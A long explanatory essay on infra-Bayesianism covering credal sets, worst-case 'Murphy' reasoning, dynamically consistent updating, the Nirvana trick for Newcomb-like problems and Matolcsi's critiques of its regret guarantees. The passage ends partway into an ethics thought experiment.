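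Demski ended the cartoon by saying that logical induction, which is not exactly Bayesian, is still the gold standard. Trolls can't make its prices swing forever, because a trader would buy low and sell high. One reader wrote that the cartoon and another of Demski's posts had convinced them that a Bayesian approach can't work for a reasoner that is part of the world it studies. This reader seems to have remembered the troll but forgotten that Eisenstat's mathematician fixes the problem while still updating by Bayes' rule on every theorem it sees.

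## What is left of infra-Bayesianism without the measure theory?

Measure theory extends probability to infinite collections of possibilities, such as all the endless histories an agent might live through. When there are only finitely many possibilities, a probability distribution is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Nearly all the ideas of infra-Bayesianism appear in this finite case, so an explainer can leave out the measure theory without losing them, though most explainers dropped some of the ideas too.

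### A coin that isn't on the list

Laplace's rule never settles on a probability of heads for Gelb's coin, because each run of heads or tails is twice as long as the one before. More data doesn't help, since each new run is about as long as all the earlier flips combined, so the rule repeats the same mistake over twice as many flips.

The rule fails because every hypothesis behind it is a coin with a fixed chance of heads, and no such coin behaves like this. This is a case of *non-realizability*, where the true environment is not among the hypotheses that the learner considers. Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that a Bayesian only needs the true hypothesis to have some probability in the prior, however small. An agent that sticks to one policy will then learn to correctly predict what happens to it. Without this "grain of truth", the agent may still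 predict correctly, but this is not guaranteed.

A programmer could add the doubling coin to the list. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained why nobody can add a full description of the world. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be less complex than the agent, but the world is more complex because it contains the agent and much else. Kosoy said that Bayesian agents therefore have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is easy to compute.

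Some readers weren't convinced by this argument. When an explainer claimed that an agent can't fit inside its own head, one reader objected that a program can contain a compressed description of itself. A reader of Gelb's post offered a puzzle about networks of points, in which a learner has to find out whether someone is computing the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can submit a network of ten points with every pair connected. The answer will be 10 for the first function and 1 for the second, so the learner can identify a function that it couldn't compute.

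Kosoy accepted the point about learning but thought it mostly immaterial. Avoiding non-realizability would require specifying a class of hypotheses that a machine could feasibly learn and that included an exact description of the universe. That seems hopeless, even if self-description is possible. Even an agent that is not part of its environment faces the problem if that environment contains another agent of similar complexity.

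### Credal sets, laws and Murphy

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some probabilities unspecified. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, of which at most 25 are red. A Bayesian must choose one probability of drawing red, while an infra-Bayesian can keep the whole range from 0 to 1/4. This range is a simple *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions.

"Closed" means the set includes its boundary, which ensures that it has a worst member. "Convex" means the set includes every mixture of its members. If the chance of red might be 1/4 or 3/4, it might also be 1/2, since someone could have tossed a coin to choose between two urns. Adding the mixtures never changes the worst case, because the average payoff under a mixture lies between the average payoffs under the members being mixed.

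The agent values a bet by its *worst-case expectation*. If C is the credal set and U is the agent's utility, this is

E_C[U] = the minimum of E_P[U] over all distributions P in C.

In the urn with at most 25 red balls, a bet that pays $1 on red is worth nothing and one that pays $1 on black is worth 75 cents. A Bayesian's values for the two bets would add up to $1. The missing 25 cents reflects the range of probabilities that the credal set allows.

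An agent also acts, so its hypotheses have to cover how the world responds. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing the next action after any history. A *law* assigns to each policy a credal set of distributions over histories. To introduce ordinary reinforcement learning, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* describes a bird that can step on any of three levers, each of which may release seeds. A law for this bird might be that lever 1 releases seeds at least 60 per cent of the time, whatever has happened before. This law doesn't constrain the other levers, which could even follow a pattern that no computer can calculate.

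*Murphy* is an imagined adversary who knows the bird's policy and does the worst the law allows. Here Murphy sets lever 1 to exactly 60 per cent and the other two to zero. A bird that always steps on lever 1 gets seeds 60 per cent of the time. One that uses the three levers equally often gets seeds 20 per cent of the time.

The difference of 40 percentage points is the second bird's *regret*, or how much more it loses than the best policy for the law would. Classical regret compares the bird with one that knows exactly how the levers work, while infra-Bayesian regret compares it with one that knows only the law. If lever 2 happens to release seeds every time, a bird that always uses lever 1 has no regret under this law, although it could be doing much better.

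### A bet against a predictor

Gelb uses a bet to show what a credal set can do. The bet is between a predictor, Omega, and two gamblers, Bob the Bayesian and Ingrid the infra-Bayesian. There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega is good at predicting both the answers and its opponent's bets, and it chooses which question to ask. The opponent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

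Bob thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1, or 5 cents. But Omega chooses between two questions, and asks one that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right about both, which has a probability of one quarter. His average result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents.

Bob can't fix this by adopting a different distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Once he has heard the question, either yes or no has a probability of at least one half under any single distribution, so one of the bets looks profitable. To decline, he would have to believe that his bet is connected with the true answer. Gelb considers that an odd causal structure to believe in. It makes sense if Omega chooses the question by predicting Bob, but then Bob needs a model of something that contains a model of him.

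Ingrid's credal set includes every way in which Omega might choose the question. If she plans to bet yes on both questions, the worst case is that Omega asks one whose answer is no whenever there is one, and she loses 47.5 cents on average. If she plans to bet yes on one and decline the other, Omega may ask the one she bets on only when its answer is no, and she loses 50 cents on average. She declines both because that guarantees zero. If the prize were more than $3, she would bet, because even a one-in-four chance of winning would then be worth taking.

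### What the agent doesn't fear

People often summarise the theory as "keep a set of distributions and prepare for the worst". A reader of one 2022 explainer naturally concluded that if the set contains every possible environment, the agent should behave as if it lived in the worst possible world, which would make it do "some crazy things".

The summary leaves out the prior. Kosoy pointed out in a forum discussion that an infra-Bayesian agent has many laws, each with its own probability, and applies worst-case reasoning only within each law. If law Λᵢ has probability pᵢ, the value of a policy π is

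p₁ × E_Λ₁(π)[U] + p₂ × E_Λ₂(π)[U] + …

Murphy chooses the worst distribution that each law allows but can't change the probabilities of the laws. Suppose the bird gives 90 per cent to a law that permits anything and 10 per cent to the law about lever 1. Under the first law, Murphy withholds the seeds whatever the bird does, so this law adds zero to the value of every policy. Always stepping on lever 1 is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06, and ignoring the levers is worth 0. The bird therefore steps on lever 1, even though it gives 90 per cent to a law under which no action guarantees seeds.

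Kosoy's example was the chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds. Some laws put a low upper limit on that chance, and an agent that learns such a law will plan accordingly. Infra-Bayesianism therefore assumes the worst only about what Kosoy called "not only unknown but unknowable".

The writer of a newsletter summary raised a harder case, in which another agent chooses every other bit of a sequence and seems to favour 1 slightly. Under a law that leaves those bits open, an infra-Bayesian agent should never bet on them. Diffractor replied that the prior can also contain a more informative law. The infra-Bayesian agent would probably bet on those bits occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

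The short summary is technically true. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, one can take a distribution from each law, average them using the prior, and collect all the averages that can arise this way. The agent then prepares for the worst member of this single set. But the prior is built into the set, which someone who hears only the summary wouldn't guess.

### An urn that reverses the agent's preference

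The summary also leaves out what the agent should do with new information. The agent goes wrong if it updates each distribution in its set separately, even though this seems like the obvious extension of Bayesian updating. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which *Balls in Urns* describes, shows why. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

Suppose the agent can choose between two bets on a single draw, each paying $1. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 1/3 if the other 60 balls are all black. "Black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 however many of those 60 are black or yellow. The agent prefers "black or yellow".

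Somebody now draws a ball and reveals only that it isn't yellow. The agent updates each distribution separately. "Red or yellow" can now win only on red, which has a probability of at least 30/90, or 1/3. "Black or yellow" can win only on black, which has a probability of zero if the urn contains no black balls. The agent now prefers "red or yellow", by 1/3 to 0.

The agent had no good reason to switch. Both bets would have won on yellow, so it could have foreseen that its choice would matter only if the ball wasn't yellow. An agent like this might pay a cent for "black or yellow" and another cent to get out of that bet a minute later.

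The bet was attractive because yellow balls would make up for any shortage of black ones. On hearing "not yellow", the agent stopped accounting for the yellow balls and considered only the possible shortage of black ones. To avoid this, it can leave the probabilities of red and black as they were, instead of scaling them up to add to 1, and keep counting the value its bet had in the excluded case. The table shows this calculation for the two extreme urns.

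| Urn | Red | Black | Value carried from yellow | "Red or yellow" | "Black or yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60 black balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | | | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst cases are again 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

Leaving the probabilities unscaled isn't enough. Suppose hypothesis A gave an observation a probability of 50 per cent and hypothesis B gave it 1 per cent. If utility runs from 0 to 1, B can contribute at most 0.01, so Murphy would nearly always pick B, even though it predicted the observation badly. The agent removes this distortion by carrying forward what it would have gained in the other 99 per cent of cases under B.

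Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy used a different example in 2020, which makes a good exercise for someone who has just learned the urn example. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it scores 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it scores 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it scores 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan is always to say "tails", which guarantees an average of 0.5.

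Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates each environment separately sees a tie, because either word might score 0. If it also counts what it would have earned on tails, it adds 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. "Tails" has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25, so the agent keeps to the plan it made before the flip.

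### The price of keeping to a plan

Suppose the agent had instead been choosing between "red" and "black", which both lose on yellow. The carried value would be zero, and after hearing "not yellow" the agent would prefer red. In both versions it has the same information and the same two colours left, but it backs black if yellow would have won and red if yellow would have lost.

Economists use *consequentialism* for the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should matter, and *dynamic consistency* for the principle that later choices should follow the original plan. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020) states that a theory of agents who dislike unknown odds generally has to give up one of the two. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007), Hanany and Klibanoff used a similar urn of 120 balls to motivate their own dynamically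 consistent way of updating sets of distributions.

Most people give up the plan. In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) had 90 people bet on an urn of 30 balls, both before and after learning that the drawn ball wasn't a certain colour. Of the 46 who disliked unknown odds, 35 abandoned their plan but respected consequentialism, and only 6 did the reverse. This suggests that an explainer can't leave this step to the reader's intuition, which will probably lead to the wrong rule, though the experiment doesn't settle which principle an AI should follow.

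### Infradistributions

An *infradistribution*, which makes this kind of updating possible, is a closed, convex set of pairs (m, c). The *measure* m is a list of numbers like probabilities, except that they needn't add up to 1, and the constant c is the value carried forward from excluded cases. To value a bet U, the agent takes each pair, multiplies each payoff by its number in m, adds up the results to get m(U), and adds c. The bet's value is the smallest of these totals. A bet that loses in every case must have value 0, and one that wins in every case must have value 1. A credal set is the special case in which every list adds up to 1 and every constant is zero.

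The full definition also includes pairs that Murphy would never choose, some of them with negative numbers in m. With these pairs added, any two sets that lead to the same values become the same set. The negative numbers appear only in intermediate steps.

Kosoy finds it more elegant to drop the set and describe an infradistribution by the function that assigns a value to every bet. For an ordinary distribution, the value of half of one bet plus half of another is the average of their values. For an infradistribution, it can be higher. In Ellsberg's urn, a $1 bet on black and a $1 bet on yellow are each worth zero in the worst case. Half of each pays 50 cents on any of the 60 balls that aren't red, so the combination is worth 1/3 of a dollar. A function with this property is *concave*, which is how the mathematics represents the benefit of hedging.

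Infra-Bayesianism's update rule was already in a 1993 paper by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in a different but equivalent form. Kosoy pointed this out after a researcher told a confused forum reader that infra-Bayesianism had supplied the good update rule that earlier work on sets of probabilities lacked. Kosoy described the main novelty as combining sets of probabilities with reinforcement learning theory, and the consequences of this for decision theory. Kosoy also doubted that guarantees about learning required a good update rule, and by then considered good learning algorithms more important.

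Dominiak and colleagues, however, list the same 1993 paper among theories that give up dynamic consistency. The two descriptions probably refer to different parts of the paper. Gilboa and Schmeidler define a family of update rules, one for each assumption about what the agent would have received in the excluded cases. An agent will keep to its plan if it assumes it would have received what the plan provides in those cases, but may not if it assumes something else, such as the best possible outcome.

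One explainer, billed as using pretty pictures and high-school mathematics, is almost entirely about the infra-Bayesian update. Its author imagines looking for a phone in a dark room, with two bell curves for where it might be and a blinking light as evidence. The update formula includes a function g, which the author describes as how much you care about things that the evidence has made unlikely. With g = 0, each curve changes roughly according to Bayes' rule. With g = 1, the curve that predicted the light badly grows enormously. The author interprets this as extreme caution, perhaps suitable where rare disasters are possible.

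In the original theory, g is the payoff that the agent would have received in the excluded cases. In the urn example, g is 0 on yellow if both bets lose there and 1 if both win. A high carried value makes a hypothesis a less attractive choice for Murphy, because the agent has already secured a lot under it. This is nearly the opposite of what the explainer suggests by drawing the carried value as extra weight on the hypothesis.

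A reader complained that the post had left them more confused than before, partly because they couldn't tell how g related to anything else. The author conceded that avoiding measure theory had made the post too hand-wavy. But the urn example needs no measure theory. The post didn't include a bet, and g has no meaning without one.

### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

A predictor like Omega raises another difficulty. In the 2022 explainer's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent may take a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1. Omega has put $100 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Environments in reinforcement learning respond to the actions an agent has taken, not to its policy, so a hypothesis can't directly state that Omega predicts correctly.

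The law instead contains two environments, one for each prediction, and doesn't specify which is real. If Murphy could freely choose between them, taking the closed box would be worth nothing in the worst case and taking both would be worth $1, so the agent would take both. The *Nirvana trick* adds an imaginary rule that gives the agent infinite reward if its action contradicts the prediction.

| Agent's choice | Omega predicted the closed box only | Omega predicted both boxes |
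|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $100 | infinite reward |
| Both boxes | infinite reward | $1 |

Murphy wants the agent to do badly and so never allows a wrong prediction, which would bring the agent the infinite reward. The worst case becomes $100 if the agent takes only the closed box and $1 if it takes both, so it takes only the closed box. Because it never receives the infinite reward, nothing it observes can conflict with the rule.

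One reader wondered what the theory had added, since someone who treats their choice as evidence about the prediction, and gives no probability to a mistake by Omega, also takes only the closed box. The explainer's author agreed that the two approaches match here, but gave *counterfactual mugging* as a case where they differ. Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays a large prize, say $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay therefore gains 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, on average.

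After seeing heads, an agent that considers only its remaining outcomes compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the $5,000 that its policy was worth on tails, so it pays, by the same calculation as in the urn example.

The interviewer on AXRP said the infinite reward itself seemed like a hack, and Kosoy acknowledged having introduced it as an ad hoc idea. A later version lets a law assign an empty set of distributions to an impossible event. Murphy then has nothing to choose from, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. Diffractor wrote in a review of the 2020 introduction that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that "pops straight out" of the most elegant form of the mathematics.

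*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the last part of Gelb's sequence, uses no infinities. It measures losses between 0 and 1 and allows probabilities to add up to less than 1. If the agent contradicts a prediction, that branch loses its probability, and the missing amount represents the probability of a logical contradiction. A missing branch causes no loss, so Murphy, who wants the loss to be large, has no reason to choose it. This version is easier to justify than an infinite reward, and it uses only arithmetic.

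The trick doesn't solve every problem with a predictor. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the $100 box only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box *on seeing it full*. An agent with that policy may still find the box empty, because Murphy can choose the environment in which Omega predicted that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the $100 box full. The agent never sees it full, so it never contradicts the prediction. This problem violates a condition called *pseudocausality*. Roughly, the condition requires that a bad policy differ from the best one in at least one situation that arises under the bad policy.

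Another reader got stuck on a similar case, Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only after predicting that the traveller will pay on reaching the city. The reader worked through the trick and found that refusing to pay led to infinite reward in every environment. But if the driver predicted a refusal, the traveller would still be in the desert, unable to contradict the prediction. If the driver predicts perfectly, this case also violates pseudocausality.

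A small chance of error by Omega solves the problem with the transparent boxes. In the 2022 explainer this works immediately, because any chance of an infinite reward makes the average reward infinite. The version with missing probability needs repeated rounds. If there is a 1 per cent chance in each round that the box is full despite the prediction, a Murphy who always predicts wrongly loses 1 per cent of the remaining probability each time. Less than 1 per cent is left after 500 rounds, and with enough rounds Murphy does better by predicting correctly.

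The newsletter writer asked whether worst-case reasoning was needed, since an agent that always assumed the best, with an infinite *penalty* for wrong predictions, would make the same choice in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy replied that only worst-case reasoning gives a lower limit on how well the agent will do when one of its laws is true.

### What four explainers kept

The table compares the picture-based explainer and the 2022 one with a long guide from 2021 and Gelb's sequence of 2025, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

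| Explainer | Prior over laws | Value of excluded cases | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to the original posts (2021) | hinted at | explained and defined | explained in general terms |
| Explainer with pictures | absent | in a formula, misinterpreted | absent |
| Explainer built around Newcomb (2022) | only in the comments | only in the comments | worked out |
| *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* | defined | absent | worked out with missing probability |

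The 2021 guide stays closest to the original posts, and its author suggests setting aside between two hours and an afternoon for it. It assumes finitely many outcomes, so a measure becomes a point in ordinary space, and goes through the conditions on an infradistribution one by one. The author admits not knowing where one of them, compactness, matters.

The guide also states its motivating assumptions separately from the mathematics: alignment needs more than experimental evidence, the guarantees have to come from a mathematical theory, and a theory of reinforcement learning is the best candidate. The author thought nearly all alignment researchers would accept that experiments aren't enough, but called the need for a mathematical theory a major source of disagreement.

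The 2022 explainer is much easier to follow. It introduces non-realizability through a world of two bits and a player who can't hold a whole Minecraft world in their head. But it defines an infradistribution as a convex set of probability distributions, which is only a special case. The prior and the carried value appear only in its author's reply to a reader who asked how the agent decides which environments to consider. Someone who read only the post could work out Newcomb's problem but would probably get the urn wrong.

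Gelb's sequence is the most careful about definitions. It defines regret for a single law and for a prior over laws, and it puts the longer proofs in companion posts such as *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability*. It uses credal sets for simplicity and goes beyond them only in the last part. The sequence never discusses updating, as a commenter on that part noticed.

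This omission doesn't make the sequence wrong. An agent that chooses its whole policy at the start and follows it never needs to update, and credal sets are enough for it. But few agents could work out in advance what to do after every possible history. An agent that makes its decisions as they arise has to update, and Diffractor and Kosoy arrived at infradistributions by trying to do this consistently.

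## What did explainers find when they looked for infra-Bayesianism's results?

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as an attempt to solve non-realizability, the problem that an agent's environment may not be among its hypotheses. An agent can update consistently and still do badly, so a newcomer might reasonably ask what performance the theory can guarantee in this case. David Matolcsi, who had trained in pure mathematics and spent three months studying the theory with Kosoy as his mentor, took up this question in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). He left out most of the mathematical machinery and looked for theorems about how well an agent does.

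### A learner that fails on one sequence

In ordinary learning theory, the goal is to find a policy with low regret in every environment on a list. "Low" means that the average regret per turn shrinks towards zero as the agent's life gets longer, so a long-lived agent can make early mistakes and still have low regret. One might hope a policy that does well across a long list will also do tolerably well in environments outside it.

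Matolcsi's first counterexample uses a list of coins, each with a fixed chance of showing 1 or 0. The agent can play X, which loses nothing, or Y, which loses 1 point, and neither affects the coin, so it should always play X. Suppose a policy plays Y for as long as the coin shows 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and plays X forever once the pattern breaks. With a fair coin, the pattern has an even chance of surviving each flip, so the expected loss is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2 points. No other coin makes the expected loss much larger. Over a million turns a couple of points hardly matter, so the policy counts as a good learner, even though it plays Y forever in a world that really does alternate.

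A longer list can include the alternating sequence. If the list contains every sequence source with finitely many internal states, including sources that move between states at random, Matolcsi uses a sequence that has a 1 at position n if n is square-free (no square above 1 divides it) and a 0 otherwise. It begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

Suppose the agent has to guess each bit, and we modify any good learner so that, while the bits so far match the square-free sequence, it guesses 0 at the square-free positions and 1 at the others. No source on the list is likely to keep producing this sequence for long, so the change adds almost nothing to the learner's regret. But on the square-free sequence, every guess is wrong. For example, every fourth bit is 0, and the agent still guesses 1 there after millions of bits.

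Matolcsi himself found these flaws contrived and wondered why any learner would have them. But a guarantee has to cover every policy that meets its conditions, and low regret on the agent's list doesn't rule this one out. The square-free sequence also follows a simple rule rather than being random, and the real world may contain many simple rules that are missing from the list.

Choosing the single best policy for a given prior doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for each 1 and 1 point for each play of Y, and its actions still have no effect on the bits. The bits then spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent plays Y until turn 1,000, a thousand 0s will follow. The agent complies, but the promised 0s don't come. A new message contains an apology and a promise of ten thousand 0s for playing Y until turn 10,000. If the prior makes honest messages fairly likely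 and all other sources of Morse code very unlikely, the agent will keep acting on these false promises for a large part of its life.

A more natural prior may resist such tricks. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a predictor whose prior favours sequences that short programs can produce. If every second bit is 0, the predictor learns this even if no program could calculate the other bits. Matolcsi thought something so obvious shouldn't need a hard theorem.

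### At least a quarter of the bits

If an infra-Bayesian agent's law is only that every fourth bit is 0, Murphy chooses each of the other bits after seeing the agent's guess for it. The agent can therefore guarantee only one correct guess in four, by guessing 0 at every fourth position.

Suppose a policy has low regret for this law but gets only 20 per cent of the square-free sequence right. The sequence obeys the law, so Murphy can produce it and hold the policy to 20 per cent. The best policy for the law guarantees 25 per cent, so this policy's regret is at least 5 percentage points however long the agent lives, which contradicts the assumption that it is low. The same argument rules out any long-run score below 25 per cent, and it works for any other sequence with a 0 at every fourth position.

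The guarantee doesn't determine which bits the agent will get right. About 61 per cent of whole numbers are square-free, so an agent that always guesses 1 on this sequence scores 61 per cent while getting every fourth bit wrong. This doesn't increase its regret, because Murphy has harsher options under the law. Adding the law that every ninth bit is also 0 raises the guarantee to one third, the share of positions divisible by 4 or 9. Similar laws for 25, 49 and the squares of all the other primes never raise it above 39 per cent, so the agent can still meet the guarantee without learning that every fourth bit is 0.

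Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with this and would have preferred a proof that the agent learns the bits it could easily predict. Kosoy thought that was the wrong goal because, in general, an agent's guesses may affect what comes next. A wrong guess at one position might make several other bits easier to guess, and an agent that gives up one correct guess to gain three is doing better. The connection might be physical, or purely logical, as when a predictor reasons about the agent.

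Kosoy's reply is convincing where guesses have consequences, but in the square-free example they have none, and an older kind of guarantee is much stronger. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees doing nearly as well as the best strategy on a list. If the list includes "guess 0 at multiples of 4 and 9, and 1 elsewhere", an agnostic learner will eventually get about 94 per cent of the square-free sequence right. The case for laws is that agnostic guarantees are hard to obtain once actions change the environment. Kosoy and Pathak report that in reinforcement learning these guarantees usually require impossible amounts of data.

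### The hot stove

The penalties from the Morse code example make it easiest to see how much the laws have to explain. The agent loses 10 points for each 1 and 1 point each time it plays Y. Suppose its policy is to play Y while the bits match the square-free sequence, and X otherwise. Murphy can exploit this flaw by producing that sequence, or ignore the flaw and show as many 1s as the law allows. The table gives the agent's average loss per turn in each case.

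| What the law fixes | Murphy shows every 1 allowed | Murphy produces the square-free sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7.08 |
| Every fourth bit is 0 | 7.5 | 7.08 |
| Every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 | 6.67 | 7.08 |

Murphy gains by exploiting the flaw only under the last law, so only that law gives the policy noticeable regret and excludes it. Under the other two, the square-free sequence contains too many 0s for Murphy ever to choose it just to make the agent lose one extra point.

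Matolcsi turned this into a story. An agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but has no laws about anything else. It is raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, which is what it expects in a world run by Murphy. When the rain stops, the agent suspects that Murphy is trying to lure it to the stove, and keeps its hands away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together outweigh the harm of a burn, so Murphy can't have been luring it to the stove. None of the agent's laws explains such luck, so the low-regret requirement no longer constrains what it does, and it may even celebrate by touching the stove.

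He admitted that the story was somewhat unfair, because adding one law that explains most of the good luck restores the guarantee, as in the last row of the table. He also considered a general repair in which the agent has many laws of the form "the stove always burns, and everything else costs at most c per turn on average", each with a different value of c. An agent with moderate luck would then find a law that fits.

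The difficulty is deciding what period the average covers. A law could require at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns, but if good and bad luck come in longer and longer runs, like the heads and tails of Gelb's doubling coin, they will eventually violate any law with a fixed period.

The average could instead cover the agent's whole life, but then the law has to include the length of that life. Matolcsi gives the example of a stove that burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold. The agent can test this law only by burning its hand for half its life. It wastes those years if the law is false, but if it never runs the test and the law is true, it misses the gold. A longer life doesn't help, because the test gets longer too. If the stove instead started making gold after a fixed 10,000 burns, the test would take only a small part of a sufficiently long life. So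 a theory of learning can't admit every law about a whole lifetime, though the example leaves open whether a small family of such laws would be harmless.

Kosoy answered in the comments that an agent that touches the stove is exploring. Early chemists probably looked just as foolish when they mixed substances to see what would happen, and their work led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi replied that his agent had already been burned many times. Occasional exploration didn't bother him, but he found it odd that a change in the weather could cancel the guarantee.

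Kosoy conceded that the regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove, but expected natural algorithms to behave better than the bound requires. A typical algorithm picks a law that still fits the observations and follows the best policy for that law, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible law made that worthwhile.

Kosoy then looked for a stricter requirement, and suggested that the agent should have to settle on a policy that stays optimal when the true law contains a little noise, so that good things sometimes happen by accident. Kosoy soon withdrew this idea because several laws can be true at once, some more detailed than others, and in general no single policy is optimal for all of them. For example, an agent that knows nothing about its world shouldn't give something up for an action with no known benefit, but under a more detailed law, doing so might bring good luck.

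Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never finish learning that the stove always burns. It has to keep exploring, because touching the stove might help in some way it hasn't yet tested. Only a perfect model of the world would rule that out, and an agent with a perfect model is never surprised by good luck. This explains an occasional burn, but under the first row of the table, an agent could touch the stove on every turn and still have low regret for as long as the unexplained luck lasts.

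The remaining hope is a set of laws that covers most of what happens and is still simple enough for the agent to handle. Matolcsi doubted that anyone would find one, and suspected that the laws would have to be almost as detailed as the full descriptions they were meant to replace. Kosoy thought it natural to assume that a rich and manageable prior exists. Deep learning's simple algorithms work across very different subjects. There is probably a mathematical explanation for this, which Kosoy expected to take the form of such a prior. Deep learning's success suggests that the world has regularities a machine can learn, but it doesn't show how to write them down as laws.

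None of these guarantees cover *traps* either, which are actions with irreversible consequences. Matolcsi describes two worlds. In one, playing X on the first turn leads to permanent bliss and playing Y leads to permanent misery, and in the other it is the reverse. No policy has low regret in both. Ordinary learning theory has the same limitation, and infra-Bayesianism isn't designed to remove it. For an AI that might do irreversible damage, this limitation seems at least as serious as the hot stove problem.

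### Internal and external results

John Wentworth, who had called for distillers, publicly asked for the main definitions and results of infra-Bayesianism. Matolcsi responded with a shorter, non-technical explanation and wrote that he didn't know of many major results. Kosoy pointed him to a list, which led him to distinguish *internal* results, which are about a theory's own objects, from *external* results, which answer questions people already had.

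His example was complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Cauchy's integral formula, one of its most beautiful theorems, is about those functions themselves. But complex analysis became widely respected partly because it was also used to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. People had cared about primes long before anyone studied complex functions. Matolcsi agreed that infra-Bayesianism needed internal results first, but thought outsiders greatly overestimated how many external ones it had. A group of young researchers once asked him whether they could already combine several competing scientific theories in one infra-Bayesian model.

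He had made a similar mistake himself. In a separate, mostly critical review from the same year, he recalled that when he saw the many formulas following the problems at the start of the original posts, he assumed they solved a large part of those problems. He found mostly definitions and conjectures. He didn't blame Kosoy for this, since basically only two people had worked on very hard questions for a few years. But he advised newcomers to try the questions in their own way before spending months on the existing mathematics.

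Kosoy replied that whether a result is internal depends on the problem one starts with. Most of complex analysis is internal for someone who cares only about primes, but external if complex functions are the natural way to state the original problem. Kosoy wanted to create a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, with infra-Bayesianism as part of it. Regret bounds for very simple learning problems might be steps towards stronger ones. Kosoy argued that it would be strange to call a strong enough bound internal, because it would be good evidence that an algorithm was close to human-level general intelligence.

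Matolcsi had already counted the theory's treatment of Newcomb's problem as external, although it has no application to existing AI systems. A critic could insist on such applications, but that would be a stricter standard than Matolcsi's. Kosoy's claim about Newcomb's problem concerns learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner can discover the right choice by playing the game repeatedly, but it fails in other games with a predictor. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward in those games too, if they satisfy pseudocausality.

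Kosoy is right that one can't judge a young theory only by its uses. But the imagined bound would impress outsiders because they could learn from it how an algorithm performs in environments they already cared about, which is close to what Matolcsi meant by "external". By that standard the one-quarter guarantee also counts as external, though it is weak, because anyone can understand it without knowing what a law is.

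Matolcsi's review also questioned whether such results would matter for real AI systems. The argument for studying ideal agents is that capable systems will approximate them. For example, nobody can tell from AlphaZero's neural network how it would respond to an attempt at the scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate. But perfect play avoids that mate, and AlphaZero is probably close enough to perfect play to avoid it too. Matolcsi, however, doubted that knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would have helped the British generals predict Napoleon's movements. He expected the first dangerous AIs to be, like Napoleon, bundles of improvised heuristics.

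The motivating assumption is that an AI will closely resemble an ideal agent by the time it becomes dangerous. The chess comparison supports this only for systems already excellent at a well-defined task, and the Napoleon comparison holds only if an AI's methods will be as untidy as a person's. Kosoy hoped that people would either build AI on principles they understood or learn enough about deep learning to connect it with the theory, but Matolcsi thought both unlikely.

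### Torture for an ice cream

Matolcsi's other objection concerns what a pessimistic agent would value. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory of Kosoy's, an agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs. The theory's mathematics doesn't allow any computation to have negative value (the *monotonicity principle*), so the agent acts as if nothing could be worse than not existing. Matolcsi argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same behaviour, given one assumption about ethics.

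The assumption is that the badness of exact copies of the same suffering grows more slowly than their number. If a computer simulates a person in agony and checks each step by running it twice, most people wouldn't call that twice as bad. Now suppose someone offers the agent a deal: if it creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years, a child will get an ice cream.

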